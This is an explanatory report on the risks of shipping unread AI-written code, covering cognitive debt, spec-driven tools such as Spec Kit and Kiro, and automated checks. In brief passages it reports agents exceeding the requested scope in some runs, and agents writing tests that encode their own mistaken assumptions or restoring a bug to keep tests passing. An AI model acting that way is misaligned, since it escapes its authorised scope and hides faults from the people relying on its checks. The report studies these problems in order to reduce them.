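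Defenders of unread code don't need the compiler analogy to reach their conclusion. Schluntz also draws a comparison with managers, who have always had to judge work they couldn't do themselves. A chief executive who knows little accounting can check a few figures they do understand, and a product manager can try out a feature without reading its code. Their argument then depends on whether someone can check the result, even if the model had to guess what they meant.

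A case from Trail of Bits partly supports this reply. Vendetect, the company's tool for detecting copied code, crashed for one user, and Claude rewrote the function it identified as the cause. The rewrite stopped the crash but also left the tool producing no output. Claude's explanation had seemed plausible to the engineer who reviewed the change, but the engineer found the mistake by running the tool and its tests. Checking behaviour caught an error that reading the explanation had missed, although a user who checked only for the crash would have accepted the change.

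Willison finds the comparison with managers tempting and uncomfortable. An engineer at a large company will use another team's image-resizing service without reading its code, and Willison now treats coding agents in much the same way, even for some production work. But unlike Claude Code, the other team has a reputation to lose and can be held to account. Willison also sees a risk of what safety researchers call the normalization of deviance, in which people get used to skipping a precaution because nothing has gone wrong so far. Each time unread code works, engineers become more likely to trust the agent when it makes a mistake.

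## The case for understanding the code before it ships

Willison set a stricter standard in March 2025 with a "golden rule" of never committing AI-written production code without being able to explain to somebody else exactly what it does. Willison has since stopped reading every line and admits to feeling guilty about it.

The rule expresses the main alternative to judging software by its behaviour, which is that someone should be able to explain the code and answer for it before it goes into production. A person can be answerable for code they can't explain. The clinic owner, for example, will have to answer to patients for leaked records even if they can't read the app's code. But whoever answers for a program also has to get it repaired, perhaps within the hour, and that is difficult if nobody knows how it works.

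Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who founded the research group Google Brain, objects to the term "vibe coding" because it hides how much thought the work takes. According to Slashdot's *Andrew Ng Says Vibe Coding is a Bad Name*, Ng told a conference in May 2025 that the name makes people think they can simply accept one suggestion and reject the next, whereas a day of coding with AI left him exhausted. Ng is happy for AI to write the code, and he later advised people to stop coding by hand, according to ITPro's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng thinks everyone should learn programming*. Ng and Karpathy were probably both describing their own work accurately, though Karpathy was using the strict sense of the term and Ng the broad one.

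### The warning about "vibe slop"

Mario Zechner and Armin Ronacher built Pi, the harness inside the popular AI agent OpenClaw, and both use AI for drudge work. In *The AI Superstars Who Say a ‘Vibe Slop’ Crisis Is Coming*, a Wall Street Journal column, Mims (2026) reports their warning that companies are accepting buggy software, outages and security holes in exchange for short-term productivity. They use "vibe slop" to mean software that people get by prompting an AI when they should have done the hard work of designing and testing.

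Zechner (2026), in *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, explains how this might happen. People also write duplicated code and pointless functions, but one person can add only so many in a day, usually learns from them, and eventually gets frustrated enough to clean them up. A group of agents can add them far faster, and the mess causes no trouble until a new feature won't fit or a release deletes users' data. Zechner argues that by then agents can't easily repair the program. An agent has to search for the code it needs to change or reuse, and it misses more of that code as the codebase grows. It then rewrites code that already exists.

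Zechner admits that the evidence for a general decline in software is anecdotal, and one of the main examples is disputed. Zechner told Mims that Claude Code was among the most broken programs Zechner had ever used, and blamed its developers' use of AI. Catherine Wu, head of product for Claude Code, said its display flickered because the team was moving fast and putting new features first, and that the flicker was largely fixed. The argument about search is also based on agents from early 2026, and newer ones may miss less.

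The two sides agree more about responsibility. Wu told Mims that "the human still has the end responsibility". Rohan Varma, who leads the team behind OpenAI's coding tool Codex, said Codex can do much of the checking, but human engineers remain responsible for reviewing AI-written code in critical infrastructure. The two sides still disagree about how much of the code the responsible person has to understand.

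### Naur's argument that the text is not the whole program

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur gave a reason for understanding code that applies however good the code is. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he concludes that the main aim of programming is for programmers to build a theory of how the program solves the problem at hand. Someone who has a theory, in the sense Naur takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, can do a thing and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Someone with a theory of the clinic's app could say how its time slots relate to the doctors' working hours, why patients can't cancel on the day, and what would have to change if the clinic hired a third doctor.

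Naur's first example is a compiler that one group had built and a second group wanted to extend to a slightly larger language. The second group had the code, full documentation and personal advice from the first. Several of its proposals still ignored features that the design already offered and added patches that would have ruined it. The original group spotted these problems at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over without the original group's help. About ten years on, the old structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

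Programmers do learn to maintain programs whose original programmers have left, so Naur's claim that a program's theory can't be rebuilt from its documentation alone seems too strong. But the code and its documentation can easily leave out part of what the makers knew. The clinic's code contains a 24-hour limit on cancellations, but it doesn't show whether the owner chose 24 hours because of the staff rota or because it sounded reasonable.

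Naur could also assume that the people who wrote a program had once understood it, but in strict vibe coding it's possible that nobody ever did.

A common reply is that programmers have always shipped libraries they haven't read. This shows that no one person has to understand everything, but Naur's argument doesn't require that. A widely used library usually has maintainers who understand it and thousands of users who report its faults, while the clinic's app has one user and no maintainers who understand it. The reply is weaker for obscure or abandoned libraries, which can be as poorly understood as the app. It is also getting harder to tell these from well-maintained libraries. Willison can now produce a repository with a hundred commits, a polished description and thorough tests in half an hour, so he puts more trust in software that somebody has used daily for two weeks.

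### Cognitive debt

In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Storey (2026) applies Naur's argument to AI-written software. Technical debt lies in the code. Cognitive debt is the loss of a team's shared understanding of its system, and intent debt is the lack of any record of goals, limits and reasons. Storey describes a student team on an entrepreneurship course that could barely change its product by week eight, because simple changes broke things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them, nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

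*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines cognitive debt as the gap between what people understand and what their present or future work requires them to understand. (Some writers call this "comprehension debt", often when they mean one person's gap.) By this definition, a throwaway tool that nobody will change carries almost no debt, however little its maker understands it, and defenders of unread code could accept that. The clinic's app carries a lot, because the clinic will keep changing.

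*The Tower Keeps Rising* (Ronacher, 2026) describes how a team can stop understanding its own system without noticing. Before agents, a programmer who wanted to change a colleague's storage code usually had to read it and ask questions, and both found out whether they still understood the system. Now one programmer can have an agent add a login method while another has an agent rebuild the database. Neither needs to talk to the other, so unlike the builders of Babel, they can keep building after they have stopped understanding one another.

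Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners, and found similar complaints. One writer describes a ten-minute repair turning into a four-hour investigation because nobody understood the system. But they selected sources that discuss cognitive debt, and many of these respond to an earlier post by Storey. The review is good evidence of what worries practitioners but provides little evidence of how often the problem occurs.

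### Experiments on what people understand afterwards

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested whether people understand code less well when a model has helped to write it. Thirty-five students, academics and developers each wrote one short Java program by hand and another with a chat model. For a third program, they only read the description. The experimenter then planted faults in all three programs, such as a reversed condition or a number that was off by one, and asked the participants without warning to find them.

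| | Written by hand | Written with the model | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

Prompting a model and fitting its answer into a program builds some understanding of the code, though less than writing it does. The model still saved participants time overall. Programming took about ten minutes less per task, while the search for faults took thirty seconds longer. However, participants missed 20% of the faults in the code they had made with the model, compared with 11.5% in code they had written themselves. They didn't obviously spend the saved time on extra checking.

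The programs were tiny, and people saw them again in the same session. The difference in time per fault found between the first two columns was only just statistically significant. The gap could well be wider with a large program, but it might be narrower after a year, since people forget their own code too.

Coding agents may weaken people's understanding of their code more than chatbots do. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Half used an agent that edited their files, and half used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent users finished faster and more accurately but did much worse on questions about their own code. The two groups did about equally well when they had to extend their programs without the agent, but the agent users had started from better code and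 did worse once the analysis accounted for that.

Both studies used models much less capable than those of late 2026. A better model leaves people fewer errors to fix, and several of Oertel's participants said they had learned the code by fixing errors. But people with fewer errors to fix also need that knowledge less often.

### Asking the model to explain or rewrite the code

If a model can explain any piece of code on request, people could perhaps put off understanding it until they need to. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 52 mostly junior engineers worked with a library new to them. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. But participants who asked the assistant for explanations or about concepts averaged 65% or more,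 while those who left the coding or debugging to it averaged under 40%. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites another trial, with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores, mainly among people who had asked it for explanations.

In both trials the participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. Balepur and colleagues found no benefit from asking for explanations. The six agent users who asked for an explanation of the codebase averaged 64% on the comprehension questions, about the same as those who pasted in the task's requirements.

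The model's explanations work best for what the code does, because someone can check them by running it. They are much less reliable for why the code was written that way. If nobody recorded the reason for the 24-hour limit, the model can only guess, and one practitioner quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues warns that it may confidently invent a reason. Storey adds that AI-written documentation can make a team appear to understand its code, which makes cognitive debt harder to notice.

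Teams can also leave the repairs to the model. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes interviews with developers who hand a bug back to the AI and then rerun their tests, and concludes that this bypasses comprehension debt without reducing it. That may be good enough while the agent succeeds, but if it fails, the team has to start learning the program during an emergency.

A more radical reply is that nobody needs to understand old code if an agent can write a replacement in an afternoon. Naur would have partly agreed, since he thought a new team should usually discard a program whose theory had been lost and solve the problem afresh. Storey likewise suggests having an agent reimplement a feature as a way to rebuild understanding. But both expect the benefit to come from people working through the problem again, which an owner who only asks an agent for a replacement doesn't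 do.

Regeneration suits small programs with written requirements. The clinic's requirements are scattered over fifty messages, and some exist only in the code. An agent that started over from the original six words could easily assume again that there is only one doctor. It would also have to carry over every existing booking, and someone would have to know the old app well enough to notice what the new one was missing.

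### Agentic engineering

Karpathy calls the disciplined alternative to vibe coding "agentic engineering". At a 2026 event held by the investment firm Sequoia, he said the point was to go faster while keeping the quality standards of professional software. *Agentic Engineering* quotes the talk: "You are still responsible for your software just as before".

Suppose the clinic hires an engineer to add text-message reminders. The practices that these writers and the practitioners in Tavantzis and colleagues' review recommend would look roughly like this:

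1. **Plan.** The engineer writes down who gets a reminder, when, and why, before the agent writes any code.
2. **Small changes.** The agent first builds only the part that sends one message. One practitioner's rule is never to generate more than they can review in a sitting, and Zechner recommends a daily limit for the same reason.
3. **Tests.** One test checks that a cancelled appointment triggers no reminder.
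4. **Review.** Before merging the change, the engineer explains how it works, how it can fail and why they chose this approach. Some teams call this a comprehension gate, and one suggestion is for the agent to quiz the developer and block the commit until the answers are good enough.

Zechner would also write the overall architecture by hand, because people learn what they are building by doing that work. Others reserve that kind of care for logins, payments and the deletion of data. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, wants a higher standard for production code written by Claude than for code written by people. Most of the safeguards he lists in a September 2026 post, which Willison quotes, are automated, including tests, security reviews and daily runs that feed programs unexpected input. These can catch faults without anyone understanding the code better.

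It isn't clear how well any of this preserves understanding. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) notes that no study has traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the seven agent users who accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, compared with 62% for the six who accepted them automatically. But the file-by-file group already knew more about web programming, and they still scored below the average for students who had written the code themselves.

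## The case for writing the specification first

Spec-driven development centres the work on a written plan, the first step of agentic engineering. The person and the model agree on requirements, then on a technical design and a list of tasks, before the agent writes any code. The specification stays in the project as the reference for what the program should do. In vibe coding, the intent disappears with the chat session, as *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out. Teammates can't review it and later agents can't read it.

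The idea is old. Software engineers have argued for five decades that a specification should come before the code, but specifications took a lot of work to write and soon went out of date. Agarwal and colleagues think the practice has returned because agents can read ordinary language and help draft a specification in minutes. They found specification files in 73,030 public GitHub repositories, almost all first committed in 2025 or later. (A single app generator accounts for 13,749 of these repositories.)

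Teams differ in how long they keep the specification. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, distinguishes three levels. A *spec-first* team writes a specification for one task and may then discard it, while a *spec-anchored* team keeps it and updates it as the feature changes. A *spec-as-source* team edits only the specification, never the code.

### Where a person approves the work in Spec Kit and Kiro

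Spec Kit is GitHub's open-source toolkit, which adds a series of commands to an existing coding agent. GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* recommends nine steps for features that will go into production. For the clinic's booking app, they would go roughly like this:

| Step | What the agent does | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Records rules that apply to every later step | States the rules, for example that every page must work on a phone |
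| Specify | Turns a description into a specification | Describes the app |
| Clarify | Asks about unclear points and adds the answers | Answers, for example, how long an appointment lasts |
| Plan | Writes the technical design | Chooses the technology |
| Checklist | Lists criteria for complete and clear requirements | Ticks each criterion that the specification meets |
| Tasks | Breaks the design into ordered tasks | Can read the list |
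| Analyze | Reports gaps and conflicts between the documents | Has them fixed |
| Implement | Writes the code | Decides whether to go ahead if any criterion is still unticked |
| Converge | Compares the code with the documents and adds missing tasks | Repeats the last two steps until nothing is missing, then reviews the result |

The checklist is the only formal sign-off. At other steps, the owner approves a document by typing the next command, whether or not they have read it. GitHub also describes a shorter path for smaller features that skips the clarifying questions, the checklist and the analysis.

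Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, has fewer steps and more explicit approvals. According to Kiro's *Requirements-First Workflow*, the agent first writes a requirements file, and the owner adds missing cases and confirms it. The agent then writes a design, which the owner checks for feasibility, and a task list, which the owner reviews before starting the build. To change the requirements later, the owner edits the requirements file and clicks a button to update the design and tasks.

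Approval can take very little effort. According to Kiro's tutorial, users can approve the design after reading it by typing "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). Kiro's *Feature Specs* recommends a mode called Quick Spec for well-understood features. In this mode, Kiro asks its questions at the start and then produces all three documents without stopping for approval. The clinic owner could probably judge the requirements but not the design, so their approval of the design would mean little in either tool.

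### From one sentence to three requirements

Suppose the owner writes, "Patients can book, cancel and look up their appointments." Kiro writes requirements in EARS (the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax), where each requirement names an event and what the system shall do in response. After some corrections, the owner might approve the following requirements. The third departs from the format because it describes something that must never happen.

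| Requirement | Acceptance criteria |
|---|---|
| When a patient chooses a free time with a doctor, the system shall book it and let nobody else book that doctor at that time. | With Dr Shah booked at ten, a second patient can't book Dr Shah at ten but can book Dr Evans. If two patients request the same slot at the same instant, exactly one gets it. |
| When a patient cancels at least 24 hours ahead, the system shall free the slot. | For an appointment at ten on Wednesday, a patient can cancel at nine on Tuesday but not at eleven. Cancelling frees only that doctor's slot. |
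| The system shall never show a patient's booking to another patient. | A patient who opens the web address of somebody else's booking sees an error and none of its details. |

In the app's imagined first version, the owner had neither stated nor been asked about eight of the twelve decisions. These requirements settle two of those eight. Writing an example for the first requirement means naming a doctor, which exposes the assumption that the whole clinic sees one patient at a time. The third requirement decides who may see a booking, which nobody had considered.

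The requirements don't prevent the other six problems. They don't mention backups, old records, password storage or what happens when a doctor falls ill. The app could still have the time zone mistake, because it would pass every test in January. A criterion with a date in July would reveal the mistake. All three requirements use the word "patient" without defining it, so the app can still treat one email address as one patient.

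The third requirement is also harder to test than the others. It covers every way a booking could become visible, but its criterion covers only one. The app could block the web address and still show patients' names on the taken slots in the calendar. Taken literally, the requirement would also stop a mother from seeing her child's appointment if the child were registered as a separate patient. An owner who noticed this would also have found the problem with email addresses, but nothing in the format helps them notice it.

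*The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) notes that templates don't help developers judge whether they have written enough, or clearly enough, and that agents tend to fill any gaps with their own assumptions. It offers 40 practices for finding the gaps before an agent fills them. Spec Kit's clarifying questions serve the same purpose, and so does a Kiro command that checks requirements for ambiguities and conflicts.

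### Evidence that specifications improve the code

The evidence is thin, and the controlled experiments mostly leave out the person who is supposed to approve the specification.

*Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. It gave an agent 32 feature requests in five open-source projects. The agent carried out each request twice, once by coding directly and once by following Spec Kit's specification, plan and task list. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the results from 1 to 5 for completeness, correctness, style and maintainability. Direct coding averaged 3.46 and the Spec Kit workflow 3.51. The workflow scored higher in three projects and lower in two, so the 0.05 difference is very weak evidence that it improves the results.

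The scores may not be reliable either. A version of the workflow with extra checks against the existing code scored 3.66. But when people compared six pairs of results without knowing which was which, they cast 19 votes for the ordinary workflow, 8 for the version with extra checks and 33 for a tie. The experiment also approved every plan automatically, so it tested whether an agent works better after writing documents for itself, not whether it works better after a person has corrected them.

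*SWE-Proof* (2026) suggests that the benefit comes from correcting the specification. Its agents resolved 85.0% of real software issues without a specification, and writing their own first didn't improve this. When the researchers supplied a correct one, the agents resolved between 94.0% and 96.2%. Part of the gain came from learning which functions were involved, but a correct specification raised the rate by 6.9 percentage points more than that information alone. These were formal specifications, which a computer can check, so the numbers may not carry over to documents in ordinary language. The explanation probably does, since an agent can't discover that the clinic has two doctors by writing a longer document.

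A model may still benefit from writing its own requirements if it has a way to test them. *WiseSpec* (2026) describes an agent that writes requirements, judges them by running code and then revises them. The agent outperformed all the methods it was compared with.

More detail in a prompt can make the code worse. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) found that on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, vaguer descriptions sometimes led to more correct code, because particular words, names and constraints in the originals had led the models to wrong solutions. Detailed technical prompts can also raise the rate of vulnerabilities.

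Written limits seem to keep agents from doing things nobody asked for. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites a pilot experiment with 76 pairs of scenarios. The agent never went beyond the request when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do and what was out of scope. Without that passage, it went beyond the request in 17.1% of runs.

Field studies do include people, but they lack comparison groups. Abdo and Brom studied nine pieces of their own work, in which they approved every document before the agent moved on. In the four projects with surviving review reports, an AI reviewer found defects serious enough to block progress in 15 of 20 documents on first review. The documents evidently needed correction before the work began, but this doesn't show that the process improved the finished work. Only 288 of the 581 planned tasks were completed block by block, and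 five of the nine pieces were books or research documents rather than software. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports a four-month trial of Spec Kit with fourteen engineers, but states that it was not a controlled experiment.

Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for spec-driven development, and analysed Reddit discussions. Most practitioners said specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't tell how much of this was due to the models improving over the same months. One team on Reddit reported that its spec-driven runs used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) and took about twice as long. After months of use, a team concluded that it couldn't prove the approach had improved the code.

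Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come more from the person thinking through their goals than from the agent having a document. They propose an experiment in which some people write a specification and give it to the agent, others write one but withhold it, and the rest write none. If the first two groups did equally well, any habit of planning before prompting would work as well as Spec Kit or Kiro.

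Companies and advocates quote much larger benefits. In *Will AI Specification-Driven Development Redefine Software Design?*, EY promises delivery times up to 50% shorter and 40% fewer defects. Alenezi (2026), in *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering*, repeats case-study figures of 73% fewer security defects and a 50% shorter time to market, but concedes that a specification isn't worth the effort for simple projects. Agarwal and colleagues found that proponents rarely evaluate the method outside their own projects, so these figures are poor evidence of what another team should expect.

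### Long documents that people skim

In September 2025, Böckeler asked Kiro to fix a small bug and got four "user stories" with sixteen acceptance criteria. Spec Kit produced so many repetitive files for a medium-sized feature that Böckeler would rather have reviewed code. The tools have changed since then, but most of the tool users Agarwal and colleagues interviewed still read specifications only in part or had other agents review them.

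Some people hardly contribute to the specification. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) examined student projects in which agents wrote most of the specifications. The 27 prompts that asked for a specification had a median length of 120 words, and the shortest was "you can write the spec".

Skimming is dangerous because the same agent often writes the specification, the code and the tests, so all three can agree with one another and still be wrong. For example, if the agent wrongly assumes that the clinic has one doctor, it can write a requirement for one doctor, code that meets the requirement and a test that the code passes.

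Defenders reply that people don't need to read everything with equal care. The problem statement, the main decisions and the acceptance criteria express what the person wants, while much of the rest is for the agent. Most of the practitioners who set or checked acceptance criteria, or reviewed the agent's tests, didn't mention verification as a problem. That is only an association, but it is consistent with the clinic example, where the owner could check the three requirements above in a few minutes. Practitioners also avoid much of the paperwork by skipping specifications for bugs and other small tasks.

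*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) goes further and proposes that reviewers audit the specification instead of every line of the code. That would make it more important to read the specification carefully, which takes skill. *Practical Implementation Report on Introducing Spec-Driven Development Using AI Agents* (2026), which describes a university course, concludes that spec-driven development demands more expertise than vibe coding because students have to understand and verify the documents.

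### Specification drift

Code can diverge from its specification in two ways, which Agarwal and colleagues call implementation drift and spec decay. Suppose the specification lets patients cancel up to 24 hours before an appointment. If the agent sets the limit to 12 hours, that is implementation drift. If the owner later asks in the chat to change the limit to 48 hours and nobody updates the specification, that is spec decay. A test can reveal the mismatch, but a person has to decide whether the specification or the code is right.

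Böckeler saw a clear case of implementation drift. Spec Kit's research step had correctly described existing classes (building blocks of a program), but the agent mistook the notes for instructions and wrote the classes again. Newer agents still break explicit rules. Abdo and Brom cite a benchmark on which the best system complied with 70.1% of individual constraints, but only 19.0% of tasks passed every item.

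Spec decay is harder to measure. In the 266 active repositories that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, 81.5% of specification files had only one recorded commit. That figure overstates neglect, because moving a file erases its earlier history from the count and some files were never meant to change. But the students edited only 12% of their specifications after implementation started.

An outdated document can be worse than none, because agents tend to follow it. In another experiment of 320 runs that Abdo and Brom cite, agents without a corrective instruction followed an outdated instruction file over the existing code in 90.1% of their choices. Technical detail makes a specification more likely to become outdated, because details such as function and file names can change even when the program's behaviour doesn't. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 77.6% of specifications describe how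 to build the software as well as what it should do, and most of those name specific classes, functions, files or library versions.

The tools offer partial remedies for disagreements between the code and the specification. Kiro has an update button, and Spec Kit compares the code with the documents. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026), a practitioner's guide, adds the rule that the team must resolve every disagreement by fixing the code or revising the specification. But an owner who types a quick change into the chat bypasses all of this. Some practitioners instead discard the specification once the feature works and keep, for example, the acceptance tests, which stay useful for longer because they fail visibly when the behaviour changes.

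### People who learn what they want by seeing it

People think of some requirements only once they see the program, as the programmers in Sarkar and Drosos's videos did, so a specification written beforehand can't include them. Böckeler is sceptical of extensive design up front because small steps have historically been the best way to stay in control of a program.

But a draft specification also gives people something to react to. One practitioner in Agarwal and colleagues' study reads the agent's draft and asks, "is that what I want?" Correcting "one patient at a time" takes less time in a sentence than in a finished app with a database. Reviewing a draft works for rules like that one but less well for the look and feel of a page, which people can hardly judge from a description. Some practitioners therefore build a prototype first when they have only a vague idea.

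The specification could also be written after the code. *AfterVibe* (2026) presents a method that reconstructs it from the conversation and the resulting code changes. To check the reconstruction, a second agent that hasn't seen the original code tries to rebuild the program from the specification alone. If the two programs behave the same, the specification is faithful.

However, the recovered specification describes what the agent built, which may not be what the owner wanted. If the clinic's app allows only one patient at a time, the specification would probably include that rule, and the second agent would reproduce the mistake. But the owner can at least read the rule in the specification and correct it.

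### How complete a specification has to be

A specification that left the agent nothing to decide might be as hard to write as the program, and Henniger and colleagues concede that this may be true of their formal rules. Writing it in ordinary language doesn't remove the difficulty. Böckeler repeatedly generated code from one specification with a third tool, Tessl, and got different results. Making the specification more precise to get repeatable code reminded Böckeler how hard it is to write a complete and unambiguous one.

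But a useful specification can leave out whatever the model will almost certainly get right. In the earlier calculation with thirty independent assumptions, 55% of apps were flawless. If the owner settles ten of the assumptions in writing and the agent complies, the share rises to 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

The gain is larger if those ten include local facts the model can only guess, such as whether parents book for their children. The owner knows these facts but may need a question or an example to realise they matter.

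## The case for checking by machine

Once the clinic's owner has written a rule that no patient may see another patient's booking, a computer can check the app against it after every change. The check takes seconds, and the fiftieth run is as thorough as the first. Some people conclude that automatic checks should count more than human code review in deciding what to release.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) takes this view furthest, arguing that agents can serve every purpose of code review at lower cost and that having people review AI-written code is a dead end. Like Schluntz, it predicts that human reviewers will become the bottleneck. It also argues that reading a diff is a poor way for people to find the errors models make, so waiting for their review adds little assurance. Whether this is right depends on how much the automatic checks catch and whether they all miss the same faults.

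### What each kind of check can catch

The clinic could use six kinds of check:

| Check | How it works | A fault it could catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones | Two patients can both book Dr Shah at ten | Errors on inputs that no test tries |
| Runtime checks | Check a rule whenever the live app does something | A double booking, just before the app saves it | Anything the rule doesn't cover |
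| Static analysis | Examines the code without running it | Text from a web form reaches a database command unfiltered | Most mistakes about how this clinic works |
| Attack-style testing | Sends hostile requests to the running app | A patient opens someone else's booking by changing its web address | Attacks that nobody tries |
| AI review | A second model, or a fresh session of the same one, reads the change and comments on it | Cancelling one appointment frees the slot with both doctors | Faults that depend on code or facts outside the change |
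| Formal proof | A program checks a mathematical proof that the code meets a formal specification | Any series of bookings that gives two patients the same slot | Anything the specification leaves out |

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) compares tests, runtime checks and proofs by how much they cover. Tests cover a limited set of inputs, runtime checks cover whatever users actually do, and proofs cover every possible input. But runtime checks slow the program down and find a fault only when somebody triggers it, and proofs need a much more detailed specification.

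A few checks work without any knowledge of the clinic. A crash is nearly always a fault, and unfiltered text in a database command is dangerous in any app. But most checks need a statement of what the app should do. For example, an attack tool can open a patient's booking from another account. That is a breach if the account belongs to another patient, but not if it belongs to the receptionist, who needs to see bookings to do their job.

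### Shared blind spots

Suppose the clinic's tests miss 20% of faults and an AI reviewer also misses 20%. If the two are independent, the share that gets past both is

0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, or 4%

If their blind spots coincide, they miss the same 20% and the second check adds nothing.

Real checks probably fall somewhere between these cases. Suppose 10% of all faults come from a misreading of the request that both checks share, and each check independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each still misses 20% on its own, but together they miss 10% + 90% × 1/9 × 1/9, or about 11%. Adding more checks that share the misreading cannot bring the figure below 10%.

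An agent that wrongly assumes the clinic has one doctor can build that assumption into its tests as well as its code. If another agent later corrects the app, the old tests fail, and an agent told to keep all the tests passing may put the mistake back.

In experiments, models readily write such tests. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) compared tests that models wrote from buggy code with tests they wrote from the corrected version. With buggy code, the models wrote many more tests that the buggy program passes and the corrected one fails, and only 2.98% of their tests exposed the bug. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, wrote more of these misguided tests from buggy code but more useful tests from correct code, perhaps because they were better at working out what the code did.

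Writing the tests before the code avoids some of this. In *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026), tests that models wrote after faulty code detected 14% of faults, significantly fewer than tests they wrote independently. But tests written first can still share the code's misreading of the request, and they may be weak for other reasons. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), models received a description of the intended behaviour and inputs that triggered the faults, but their tests still detected at most about 30% of the faults.

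Teams often judge a set of tests by its coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. When the code is buggy, coverage is a poor guide to whether the tests will find the bug, according to *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026). For example, a test can run the clinic's one-doctor rule and still pass even if the rule is wrong.

A reviewing model from a different company might miss different errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two fresh reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. Song also couldn't confirm that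 the records of the Claude reviews were unedited model output.

Models from different companies share some errors. Song cites an analysis of over 350 models in which, on one set of benchmarks, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors, so they may be worse at catching each other's mistakes than their individual scores suggest.

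### Asking the user to confirm examples

Lahiri uses the term "intent gap" for the distance between what a user means and what the program does, and argues that only the user can say whether a specification is right. A request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. Checking the specification against the code can't settle which one the user wanted.

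TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, clarifies what the user wants by asking about tests. The model writes several candidate programs and several tests. TiCoder runs the programs, looks for a test on which their results differ, and shows it to the user. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), the user answers that the test is right, that it is wrong, or that the program never has to handle such an input. In one variant, a user who rejects a test also supplies the correct output. TiCoder then discards the candidates that conflict with the answer, a method that *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced.

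Fifteen professional developers tried TiCoder in a controlled study. They judged 84% of AI-written programs correctly, up from 40%, and with less mental effort. The tests they approved also stay in the project as checks on later changes. The study was small, though, and used short benchmark problems with the models of the time.

The method also depends on the candidates disagreeing. Suppose one candidate in five allows for several doctors. Among ten candidates, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, so the owner will probably get the question. If only one in a hundred does, the chance falls to about 10%. The questions are therefore least likely to reveal assumptions that a model makes nearly every time.

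In FlowCheck, a research tool for people who can't read code, the user specifies what should happen. *FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop page that displays "Discount applied!" while the total stays the same. The user selects the discount button and the total on the screen and states that the button must change the total. Static analysis then checks whether the code makes that connection.

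Vir and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable each build four applications over several rounds of requests, and observed 23 distinct failures. In a scheduling app, for example, a later request allowed several speakers to share a slot, and all three then dropped the rule that a speaker can take only one slot. FlowCheck's language could fully express 11 of the 23 failures. It can't handle faults that appear only when the program runs, such as the one that occurs when the two swimming club members press the button at the same instant.

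In a separate test with 30 planted faults, FlowCheck found all 30, while the best model found 26. Each fault broke a constraint that already existed, so the test shows that the checker works, but not whether the clinic's owner would think of the right constraints.

### Finding bugs in code that almost works

Models can fail to find bugs in a program even when they have an exact description of what it should do. *VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from researchers led by Salesforce, measures this with 173 model-written solutions to programming puzzles, each of which passed between 10% and 90% of the official tests. The researchers asked twelve models to write a test that would expose the bug, consisting of a valid input on which the program gives a wrong answer and the right answer for that input. In one version of the task, the models were told there was a bug, and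 in the other they first had to detect it.

| Model | Solved the puzzles itself | Exposed the bug when told of it | Noticed and exposed the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7% | 79.8% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.1% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.1% | 68.8% | 48.0% |
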